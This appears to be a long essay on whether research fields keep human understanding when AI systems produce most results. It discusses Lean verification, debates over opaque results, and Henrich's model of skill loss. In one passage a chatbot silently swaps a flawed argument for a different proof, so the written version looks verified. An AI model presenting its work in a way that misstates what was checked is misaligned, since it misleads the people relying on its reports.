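# Keeping human understanding of a field when machines produce most of its results

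## What it means for a field to understand its results

A research field can have a correct result that none of its members can explain. Such results used to be uncommon, because people found nearly all results themselves and could usually give some of the reasons for them. AI systems now find results too, including hundreds in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that in November 2026 volunteers certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, whose new ideas had yet to be explained. Whether a field can keep understanding its results under these conditions depends partly on what understanding is, and a very small example shows most of the distinctions.

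### A table and the rule behind it

A printed table could correctly list the weekday of 1 January for every year from 1901 to 2000. The entries follow the rule that the weekday moves forward by one after an ordinary year, because 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, and by two after a leap year. The rule also gives the weekday for years outside the table. Since 1 January 2000 was a Saturday and 2000 was a leap year, 1 January 2001 was a Monday.

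Someone who has only the table can answer any question it covers, and faster than someone working from the rule. But the table stops at 2000, and its owner has no reason to notice if a reprint swaps two entries. Someone who knows the rule would notice, because the weekday would advance by the wrong number of days. They could also work out at once that if the year had 364 days, a given date would always fall on the same weekday, which the owner could not learn from the table. If the table burned, only someone who knew the rule could rebuild it or teach a pupil how to make another.

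The owner may also not know what to ask. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out which answers they need, so the work cannot be divided cleanly between those who ask questions and those who answer them. A person who had never seen that weekdays depend on a remainder would be unlikely to think of the 364-day year.

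A large enough source of answers would fix some of these defects. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly answers any request, such as one for a vaccine or a proof, but gives no reasons. Unlike the table, the oracle never runs out of answers, but its users would still be unable to explain why the vaccine works, or to carry on if they lost the oracle. The oracle is an extreme example of an opaque source, which is a person, program or model whose results others can use but cannot follow how they were produced.

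A result from an opaque source can still be verified, if somebody has checked that it is correct by a method the field accepts. Heidari and Mohseni count the researchers' own validation, independent replication and computer-checked proof as such methods. An understood result is a verified result that people in the field can also explain, defend, criticise and build on. A result can remain verified after it stops being understood. For example, if the last person who could explain a theorem dies, the theorem is still true, but the field no longer understands it.

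Retention means that a community can still do and explain something after the people who first knew how have gone. Good archives help, but practitioners also have tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgment they have not written down and sometimes cannot. For example, they may sense which step in an argument is likely to fail or when an instrument is malfunctioning.

Scientists also use "reproducing a result" to mean three different things. They may rerun the check, as when a second person puts the same proof file through the same software. They may derive the result independently, by a separate route or from fresh data. Or they may do the work without the machine. Even if a field reran every check and had a second AI system derive every result independently, it might have nobody who could do the work unaided.

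### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics has the strictest method of verification, the formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite. Writing formal proofs was once very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 AI systems took over much of the writing, and a project at the AI company Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's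 Last Theorem in 11 days.

Lean's guarantee rests on its kernel, a small program that must accept every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in the number of bugs found in the kernel and other Lean checkers during 2026, once AI models had become good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with more independently written checkers and with checkers that have been formally proved reliable. There is little reason to doubt the logic of a proof that has passed several of these.

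Lean checks that a theorem's proof is valid, but not that its formal statement means what people intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, treats these as separate questions and lists human error in the statement among the risks that remain after even the most careful procedure. A small slip can make a statement false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers solve $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that ranges over all of them is false, because $0^n + 0^n = 0^n$. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and reports that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

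A passing check also does not show that the accompanying prose is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) pair the true claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$ with a wrong argument, which factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that product is $-1$, while the polynomial is $1$. When they asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a different proof, with the correct factors $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. A student who then studied the written version would learn a false argument that appeared to have been verified.

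Even when the statement is right and the prose matches the code, a proof may still lack what Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call its penumbra: the informal reasoning about why the argument works, whether it carries over to other settings and how one might rebuild it from simpler principles. Human authors supply much of this as they write. Klowden and Tao expect that a model trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but yield little insight.

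### Comprehension, criticism and the ability to carry on

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Heidari and Mohseni make the same point in philosophical terms. People can gain knowledge from someone else's testimony, but to understand something they have to grasp it themselves. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities.

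Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, where necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep using the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A student who has read a clear account of the weekday rule comprehends it, but might miss a mistake in someone else's treatment of leap years, and might be unable to work out a weekday without a phone. Heidari and Mohseni think that people can often still comprehend what AI produces, but that heavy reliance on AI more readily weakens critical assessment and capability retention. For a machine-found theorem, they would want people who can identify its key ideas, find fault with it, reproduce the argument unaided and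 extend its methods to new problems.

They require the community to have these abilities, but not every member. One person may be able to explain the algebra in a long proof and another the geometry. Drawing on earlier philosophical work, they warn that "group understanding" means nothing if no member has to grasp anything. So they require that human members grasp the result between them, and that the community as a whole can check and contest the claim. They also require this understanding to last, which means each new generation of researchers has to acquire the abilities again, and a well-kept archive does not count as a substitute.

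Heidari and Mohseni set no minimum number of people or depth of understanding. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and look at whether a practice moves the community towards these abilities or away from them. Their definition is therefore more useful for tracking a trend than for judging a single result. For example, if three elderly specialists can explain a theorem but no student is learning it, the field understands the theorem today but will probably lose that understanding.

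### From open problem to textbook

People usually have to rework a new result before a community can explain and teach it. Tao (2026) divides this work into stages in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He finds the stages by writing down what mathematicians want from problem solving and revising the answer each time it proves inadequate.

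The obvious aim is to solve as many open problems as possible, but generating a proof is only the first stage. Mathematicians already receive a steady stream of wrong proofs of famous conjectures, so somebody must verify each new one. A verified proof can still be one that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the model, so it also needs a write-up that other mathematicians can follow. Tao points to an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which by August 2026 held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to vouch for a good number of them.

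Tao also worries that a write-up can be too smooth. Where a human author struggled, the text usually shows it in an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation or an apologetic remark. Tao calls this natural friction and considers it one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge, because it shows readers where to slow down. An AI-polished proof may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he annotated in frustration when young and credits with teaching him how Bourgain thought. But this is one memory from an exceptionally strong reader, and other readers may have given up.

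Next, other mathematicians have to accept the result and digest it. They digest a correct proof by turning it into ideas they can explain and use. Referees judge it, colleagues rework it, and some of them build on it. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they cannot do all the work, because other people have to change what they know and value.

The last stage is canonicalization. The field restates a result in its natural generality, replaces the first proof with the right one, connects the result to related ones, and puts it into textbooks and teaching. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one that AI tools can do least to optimize, because mathematicians have to deliberate and reach broad agreement. Many applications become feasible only after this stage. AI systems also depend on it, because their training data include the theories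 that mathematicians have built and rebuilt this way.

### Why faster proofs leave a backlog

When people did every stage of the work, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others. People who solved a hard problem often also developed a technique and taught students to use it, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of how much a field was learning. In the October slides *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes problem solving as a proxy that was largely accurate when proofs were scarce but has become inaccurate now that they are abundant.

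If $a$ results a year reach a stage where people can handle only $d$, the backlog grows by $a - d$ every year, and only a fraction $d/a$ of the new results gets through. Suppose a field used to prove and digest 100 results a year, and machines raise the number of proofs to 1,000 a year. After five years, 4,500 results are waiting to be digested. If the field had doubled the number of people who digest results, 4,000 would still be waiting. Faster verification would not help, because the results would only wait at the next stage instead.

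Tao expects unfinished work to pile up at every stage, which he calls "proof indigestion": proofs that nobody has verified, verified proofs without a readable write-up, readable papers without referees, and published papers that nobody has fitted into the settled theory. Machines already produce results much faster than people can absorb them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and its models had worked an average of three hours on each result, by the company's account as reported in Proofs and Prompts. At one result per paper, that comes to about 2,200 hours, a little more than one person's working year. No single person could digest that much new mathematics in that time. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) identifies human attention as the scarce resource. It also calls the release pollution, but one can accept the point about attention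 without the insult.

A later generation can work through a backlog of verified proofs, provided that somebody still has the skills to read them. The backlog might also shrink if machines took on the later stages, and Tao expects them to become considerably better at exposition. It is unclear which stages people must still perform for a field to keep its understanding. Tao would keep human referees and leave canonicalization to people. Heidari and Mohseni would hand over most of the checking, as long as researchers could still defend the work and reproduce the argument unaided. These judgments are untested, because no field has yet gone a full generation with machines finding most of its results.

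These abilities can still be tested, since each shows up in what people can do. Researchers can ask people to explain a result to a newcomer, plant an error and see who finds it, or take the machine away. They can then test pupils who learned only from those people. Other evidence comes from crafts and theories whose last experts died without successors, and from fields in which machines already outperform people. None of this evidence exactly matches the case of a field where machines produce most of the results. When a craft died out, no machine continued to make its products, and an afternoon's experiment cannot measure the effects of thirty years of reliance on machines.

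## The arguments over whether opaque results threaten understanding

Long before AI, scientists relied on results they could not check, and some philosophers conclude from this that machine-made results raise no new problem. Others think something is lost when nobody at all can explain a result.

### Relying on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it can be rational to believe a claim without having evidence of one's own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has good reasons to think so, perhaps because A has spent years on the question, then B can rationally believe the claim, even if B could never do the research and would not understand A's evidence. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, believes relativity theory on this basis. It would be odd if people could rationally believe only what they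 had checked, because they would then become less rational as their culture learned more and each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, extends this kind of reasoning to AI. The example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence by a process people cannot follow. Ortmann holds that scientists may rely on an opaque system if tests have convincingly shown it to be reliable for the task and they can trust the researchers who ran the tests. AlphaFold2 meets both conditions, so on this view nobody needs a new theory of scientific trust.

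Ortmann was answering Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023). Koskinen starts from a common view among philosophers of science, that researchers who cannot check each other's work have to trust each other in a moral sense. Colleagues can hold a researcher responsible for faking data, but they cannot hold a program responsible for a bad prediction. Scientists could accept instruments they did not understand because someone else understood them and took responsibility for them. Koskinen argues that for many AI systems no such person exists. Duede likewise argues, in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

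Ortmann's position is convincing as a rule for when to use a prediction, but Hardwig's argument has a further premise that fits AI less well. One person may defer to a second, who defers to a third, but the chain "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". With AlphaFold2, it ends with the testers, who know that earlier predictions were accurate. Like B, they have good reasons to trust the source but cannot say why a particular protein has its shape. Ortmann could reply that a good record is itself evidence for the next prediction. That would justify believing the prediction, but nobody would have an explanation of the protein's shape.

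*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that three claims cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third. Heidari and Mohseni hold roughly that opaque results can be knowledge even if nobody understands them. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but treat understanding as a separate aim of science. So Ortmann may be right that scientists are entitled to use AlphaFold2, but they may still lack the understanding they wanted.

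### Machines that can answer questions

Heidari and Mohseni respond to arguments like Hardwig's. They argue that a human expert's understanding stays inside the community, where other members can question the expert, dispute the answers and hold the expert responsible. If no person understands a machine's result, the community lacks that understanding.

This reply works well for a program that returns only a protein's coordinates, but less well for a model that can discuss its proof for hours. If a mathematician asks the model why a lemma holds and follows the answer, a member of the community understands the lemma and the gap has closed. It hardly matters that the model may have found the lemma in some other way, because the mathematician can check the explanation as an argument. Explanations of a protein prediction are harder to check, because a plausible story about folding might have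 nothing to do with why the network's predictions are accurate.

So an AI that answers questions weakens the reply most in mathematics. But people still have to ask the questions and follow the answers. Until they do, they have only the opportunity to understand, which they lose if they lose access to the system. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that people could come to depend on AI to explain scientific theories as well as to generate them, with no obvious way to end that dependency.

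Some would go further and count the AI as a member of the community. Its understanding would then be part of the community's understanding, and there would be no gap to close. Heidari and Mohseni give two main replies. The first is that science aims at human understanding because it serves human ends, so a machine's understanding does not count towards that aim. The second is that today's AI systems do not answer for their claims as members do, since nobody can sanction them and they have no reputation to lose.

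The first reply nearly assumes its conclusion. Someone who thinks understanding matters wherever it occurs will reject a definition that mentions only humans. The second describes present arrangements, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities could change them. Still, there is a practical problem if only a machine understands something, because people cannot use that understanding to decide whether to trust the machine.

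### Opacity and intellectual debt

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in 2009. As Boge restates it, a process is opaque if people do not know everything relevant to how it reaches its result, and essentially opaque if they cannot. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) paraphrases Humphreys in more practical terms, calling a process opaque when the person who has to decide cannot follow its steps in time. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another by that standard.

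The difference between these kinds of opacity matters for formal proofs. Koskinen describes many AI systems as essentially opaque because their computation is too fast and complicated for anyone to grasp fully. But when such a system writes a proof in Lean, every step is there to read, and the difficulty is the length. At ten seconds a line, the 13 million lines that Anthropic's project produced for Fermat's Last Theorem would take about 36,000 hours to read, or 18 working years. A shorter proof or a good summary would help. The theorem itself is not opaque, since specialists understand an earlier human proof.

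In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer before they can explain it. This is often sensible. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding its mechanism, and that they still use lithium that way. Zittrain was more concerned about intellectual debt that accumulates, as when one system uses another's unexplained outputs. If the combined result is wrong, it may be hard to tell which part failed.

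The philosopher Eamon Duede and the sociologist James Evans describe the wider trend in *After Science* (2025). Heidari and Mohseni borrow its observation that AI increases people's control over nature faster than their understanding of it. To argue that this is dangerous, they add the premise that a society that can act on the world but no longer understands it cannot recognise or correct its own mistakes, and gradually gives up control to the systems it relies on.

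The premise is too strong as stated, because a clinical trial can show that a drug harms people even if nobody knows how the drug works. Likewise, the owner of the printed table of weekdays could find a misprint without knowing the rule by comparing the table with a second one, but would miss any mistake that both tables shared. People who lack understanding can still catch the failures they have arranged to measure. They are much less able to catch failures of a kind that nobody expected, or to catch failures when conditions have changed since the tests.

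### Three reasons to want understanding

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing understanding, and these do not support the same conclusions.

One reason to preserve human understanding is that it is good in itself. It is an achievement, and people value it beyond the knowledge that comes with it. Better machines cannot undermine this reason, because a person who leaves all the understanding to a machine does not gain any. But the reason does not establish how much understanding is worth when people must choose between it and a cure.

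Another reason for people to understand results is that they can then anticipate failures and notice when the systems they rely on go wrong. How much this matters depends on how good the other checks are. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a second system catches 90 of the errors. Ten remain, and a third system with quite different weaknesses might leave one. But if five of the original errors come from a blind spot that every system shares, those five will remain however many systems check. Human experts can help catch these only if they see what the machines miss. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would matter less if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and pursued human goals.

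The remaining reason is self-government, since people cannot decide together what to do with a technology they cannot question or correct. Heidari and Mohseni compare the choice of research goals to an election. An AI might predict the winner with certainty, but announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

The comparison is a good argument for letting people choose the goals, but a much weaker one for requiring them to understand the methods. Voters already decide on vaccines and power stations without understanding the science, and they depend on experts who can explain the options and likely consequences. They would be in trouble if their only advice came from a system that nobody could challenge. But a city can govern itself well even if nobody understands a particular theorem about prime numbers.

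The weight of each reason therefore differs between fields. In medicine, the main concern is catching errors. In pure mathematics, a proof checker already catches most logical errors, so the case for human understanding depends more on its value in itself. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis similarly thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if an intelligible account took another century or two, but would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis.

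### Delay and earlier losses

If AI could find a treatment years sooner, insisting that people lead the research might cause avoidable deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that nobody has to wait, because doctors can use a treatment that has passed its trials while researchers work out why it works, with a note in the published record that it is not yet understood. In extreme emergencies, they would even let a democratic decision suspend the requirement of understanding for the research itself.

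This deals with delay in using a result, but not with delay in finding the next one. Researchers who spend a year explaining a drug that already works cannot spend that year on a disease that has no drug. Students who carry out experiments by hand to learn the skill also work more slowly than they could. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies do not remove this delay, and say that the three reasons for valuing understanding justify it. That is easy to accept for a drug whose failure could kill people, but harder where the main benefit is the satisfaction of knowing, and they offer no way of comparing that satisfaction with lives.

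Another objection is that science has always lost understanding. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, who could still be questioned. Earlier tools also automated only single steps and left people to judge the result. Even for the four-colour theorem, which a computer helped to prove in 1976, people had designed the strategy and understood the program. AI can take over the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would have helped people notice its mistakes.

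Their answer identifies a real difference, but it depends on the word "usually", and they do not count how often lost understanding moved to a specialist and how often it disappeared. If it often disappeared and science carried on, the objection is stronger than they allow. Their test of whether understanding is growing or shrinking does not settle the matter either. Fields regularly abandon skills, often for good reasons, and someone still has to decide which ones are worth keeping. Judging whether a proof strategy is promising is probably worth keeping, while multiplying large numbers by hand probably is not.

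### Answers and solutions

In September 2026, after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that the company had given an answer but perhaps not a solution. They hold that a real solution needs a proof that is both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use to make further progress. A Lean file secures only the logical part, and they thought it unclear whether OpenAI's accompanying manuscript supplied the rest.

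They add that hardly anyone needed this distinction before AI, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its main ideas. The opposite failure, in which people have the insight but not a complete proof, is older. The geometer William Thurston announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without complete proofs, and critics complained that such work could become a roadblock for others, who could not safely build on it.

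One could object that De Toffoli and Duede are right only by their own definition of "solved", since most people would call a problem solved once someone has a correct proof. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem and offers a million-dollar prize for it, gives them some support by saying that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". In any case, the distinction between a verified result and an understood one matters more than the choice of word.

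Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further than De Toffoli and Duede. They argue that being able to turn a proof into a formal one is neither necessary nor sufficient for the proof to have epistemic value. On that view, an argument with a gap might still teach mathematicians a good deal, as Thurston's did.

Intelligibility also comes in degrees. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares two treatments of equations of degree five and higher. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves them using only arithmetic and roots. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra, but mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original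 proof.

Klainerman uses the example to show that a proof can settle a question without revealing much. The example is also somewhat reassuring about opaque proofs, because the better explanation came later and by a different route. People might likewise learn from a machine's proof that there is something to explain. But a person wrote Abel's proof and other people could follow it, so the example does not show that an explanation will arrive when nobody understands the first proof.

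Bessis makes the stronger claim that an unintelligible proof, even a correct one, adds nothing to the body of mathematics. Mathematics, on this view, grows through concepts that other people can take up, and an unintelligible proof offers none. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers: Mathlib, which people curate and can read, and "Mathslop", a store of results known to be correct through proofs nobody has understood.

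The claim is false if taken literally. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis would let them drop that assumption even if nobody understood the proof. Bessis partly concedes this, saying that such proofs may have significant residual value. A more defensible claim is that these proofs establish facts mathematicians can use but don't supply methods for attacking the next problem.

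### Optimists and critics

These arguments would matter less if machines soon produced the ideas as well as the proofs. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July 2026 that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this forecast irresponsible and doubts that a system trained to meet objectives that people set could invent new conceptual frameworks.

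Daniel Litt's essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (February 2026) makes a more detailed case for taking the machines seriously. Litt examined First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions that eleven mathematicians had released that month to test AI systems. By Litt's count, as Bessis quotes it, the systems together probably solved six to eight, more than Litt had expected. Litt predicted that within a few years AI would produce work on its own "at a level comparable to that of the best few papers", but also wondered why models with such abilities were not already proving amazing theorems. By November they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which undermined any defence of human understanding that relied on what machines could not prove.

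Litt was less impressed by the writing in the solutions. Many of the correct ones were so badly written that they were very hard to check, and their main ideas were often unclear. Human authors tended to invent useful objects and terms as they worked, while the models "usually just plow ahead". The writing will probably improve. Bessis sees nothing magical about the human brain and thinks machines will probably surpass it eventually in every part of mathematical creativity. Bessis also imagines a happier near future in which AI makes difficult subjects much easier to enter, and young mathematicians explore whole fields so fast that they baffle their elders.

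The optimists therefore have a good case that AI could increase human understanding. The critics' best argument is that people will have less reason to develop that understanding. Bessis, like Tao, thinks that proofs were once a good proxy for new ideas, and mathematicians still reward whoever proves a theorem first. Once a machine can prove a theorem first without offering the idea behind it, nobody gets credit for supplying that idea afterwards.

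Bessis has seen this happen without any AI. After leaving academia to found a machine-learning company, Bessis gave one last invited conference talk and announced a theorem in a remark on the final slide, but never wrote out the proof, hoping that some young mathematician would. Because Bessis had already claimed the result, others had little reason to write the proof.

A larger case followed in 2026, when the company Math Inc produced a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been working for years on their own version, meant to be general and reusable, and the company had drawn on their insights. It delivered 200,000 lines of code that Bessis describes as having no intelligible interface. The credit for being first was gone, and cleaning up the code would earn nobody much more. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics,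 advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies were less likely to destroy.

This is evidence that opaque results can reduce understanding even when they are correct. It comes from one project and from people who were angry about it, so it does not show how common the problem is. The harm also depended on how mathematicians award credit, which they could change.

The number theorist Michael Harris is more pessimistic in his essay *Knowledge Collapse* (Boston Review, June 2026). Harris holds that mathematical understanding exists only within a shared culture, whose proofs, diagrams and definitions must be freely available. Proof checkers verify logical validity, but Harris writes that on their own "they do not make us wiser". On this view, the Riemann hypothesis matters because mathematicians want to know why the primes behave as they do. Computers have already confirmed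 the hypothesis far more accurately than any commercial purpose requires.

Andrew Blumberg, one of the First Proof mathematicians, told Harris that the culture also affects how people read. Human mathematicians have reputations to protect, so colleagues tend to assume that their proofs were written in good faith. A machine has no reputation to protect and can produce wrong proofs endlessly. Formal checking now removes much of this problem for proofs, but cannot do so for prose explanations.

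Harris also objects that AI companies keep their training methods secret, and that they want to sell intelligence but see no commercial value in understanding. The complaint about secrecy is fair for the methods but applies less well to the results, since OpenAI released its October proofs publicly. People outside the companies can build a shared understanding of those proofs if they have the time and a reason to do it.

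Harris takes the phrase "knowledge collapse" from an economic model and quotes its bleakest outcome, in which all human knowledge eventually disappears. The abstract of the paper presenting the model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), describes a more conditional collapse, in which general knowledge can vanish if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts in response. Better sharing of what people have learned makes the collapse less likely.

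## Mathematical models of how skills and knowledge die out

The model behind the phrase "knowledge collapse" is one of several mathematical models of when a community loses what it knows. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed an influential earlier one in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain how the people of Tasmania could have lost useful tools over thousands of years while being as intelligent and as willing to learn as anyone else.

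### Learning from the best netmaker

Suppose $N$ people in each generation learn to make fishing nets, and a single number measures each person's skill. They all copy the best netmaker of the previous generation. Netmaking is hard to learn by watching, so most of them end up less skilled than the person they copied, though a few end up more skilled through luck or experiment.

Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The curve peaks $\alpha$ below the best netmaker's skill, so $\alpha$ is the most common shortfall, and $\beta$ sets how widely the learners differ. The long tail raises the average slightly above the peak, so the average learner falls short by $\alpha - 0.577\beta$.

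The learners also start from a good position, because they copied the best netmaker and not an average one. In a group of $N$ people whose skills follow this curve, the best can be expected to beat the average by $\beta \ln N$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by this head start minus the average shortfall:

$$\Delta \bar z = \beta \ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$$

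Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out, which happens at a critical number of learners:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, the critical number is about 616. Average skill rises by about $0.5\beta$ a generation with 1,000 learners and falls by about $1.8\beta$ with 100. Each learner has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the master, so the chance that at least one does is about 60% among 1,000 learners and 9% among 100.

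Variety among the learners helps because an occasional mistake is an improvement, which the next generation copies. If everyone made the same mistakes, $\beta$ would be small and even a large group could lose the skill. Each extra person helps less as the group grows, because each doubling adds the same $0.7\beta$. But a group just above the critical number is still vulnerable. If the number of netmakers fell from 1,000 to 500, their skill would slowly decline instead of slowly improving.

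Harder skills need more learners. Sustaining a skill takes about 31 people when $\alpha/\beta$ is 4 and almost 1,700 when it is 8. If a population fell from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it would keep improving at the first skill and start to lose the second. Henrich expects the decline to end when people switch to a simpler technique that their numbers can support.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved a little over the same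 period. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 people on the island would have been learning any given craft, too few to sustain the hardest ones.

Others have suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their cold, wet climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is even colder but people fished with nets and spears, sewed capes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. The Fuegians were also more numerous and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate alone an unlikely explanation, although two places can differ in many other ways.

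The anthropologist Dwight Read criticized the model in 2006, objecting among other things that learners could not find the best practitioner on a whole island and that local groups had little contact. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied that if people can copy only the best person nearby, losses become more likely because they are learning from a smaller group. He also argued that local groups did have contact, since hunting with dogs spread quickly across Tasmania after Europeans came and stone from one quarry turns up along much of the coast.

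In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copies only a parent, or only does what most people do, larger groups have no advantage. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that foragers often learn from their parents first and later from anyone who does better. Henrich's original paper had shown that the critical number stays the same when most people copy their parents, as long as some copy the most skilled person. If one learner in ten copies the most skilled person, skill rises or falls a tenth as fast as it would if everyone did. Henrich's side has the better argument on this point.

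The critics are more convincing about Tasmania itself. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which the critics call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude. If the critics are right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this one example.

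Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But the 2016 critique, which Collard co-wrote, counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside other possible causes, such as environmental risk, and only two of them found the predicted link.

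Henrich and colleagues object that such studies count the people in each group and ignore the neighbours they learned from. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know who learned from whom. Henrich's side also cites laboratory experiments on group size, which avoid that difficulty.

### Fewer practitioners, with machines doing the work

Henrich's model does not include machines, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Suppose that $\alpha/\beta$ is 7 and that 1,000 people in a field can find a certain kind of proof unaided, but only 100 still learn to do so once machines can. In the model, the average skill of the smaller group would fall by $1.8\beta$ each generation of researchers, even if they were as talented and well taught as their predecessors.

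Books and recorded lectures could prevent this, as could AI tutors, which might teach researchers better than a busy expert can. If better teaching halved $\alpha$ and left $\beta$ unchanged, the critical number would fall from 616 to 19. However, students who all learned from the same tutor might become more alike, which would lower $\beta$. If $\beta$ fell to a third of its old value while $\alpha$ halved, the critical number would rise to about 20,400.

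Students might also copy the machine directly. Its ability would not decline when an expert retired, so people's average skill could settle at a fixed distance below the machine's. But this works only if people can follow the machine's methods.

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people become more skilled by practising, so a community that loses its gifted members can make up for it by practising longer. This fits modern professions, where specialists routinely practise for long hours, better than it fits island societies. A hundred full-time specialists may preserve more than a thousand people who practise occasionally, so a field could lose most of its practitioners and still keep a skill if the remaining ones had the time and pay to concentrate on it.

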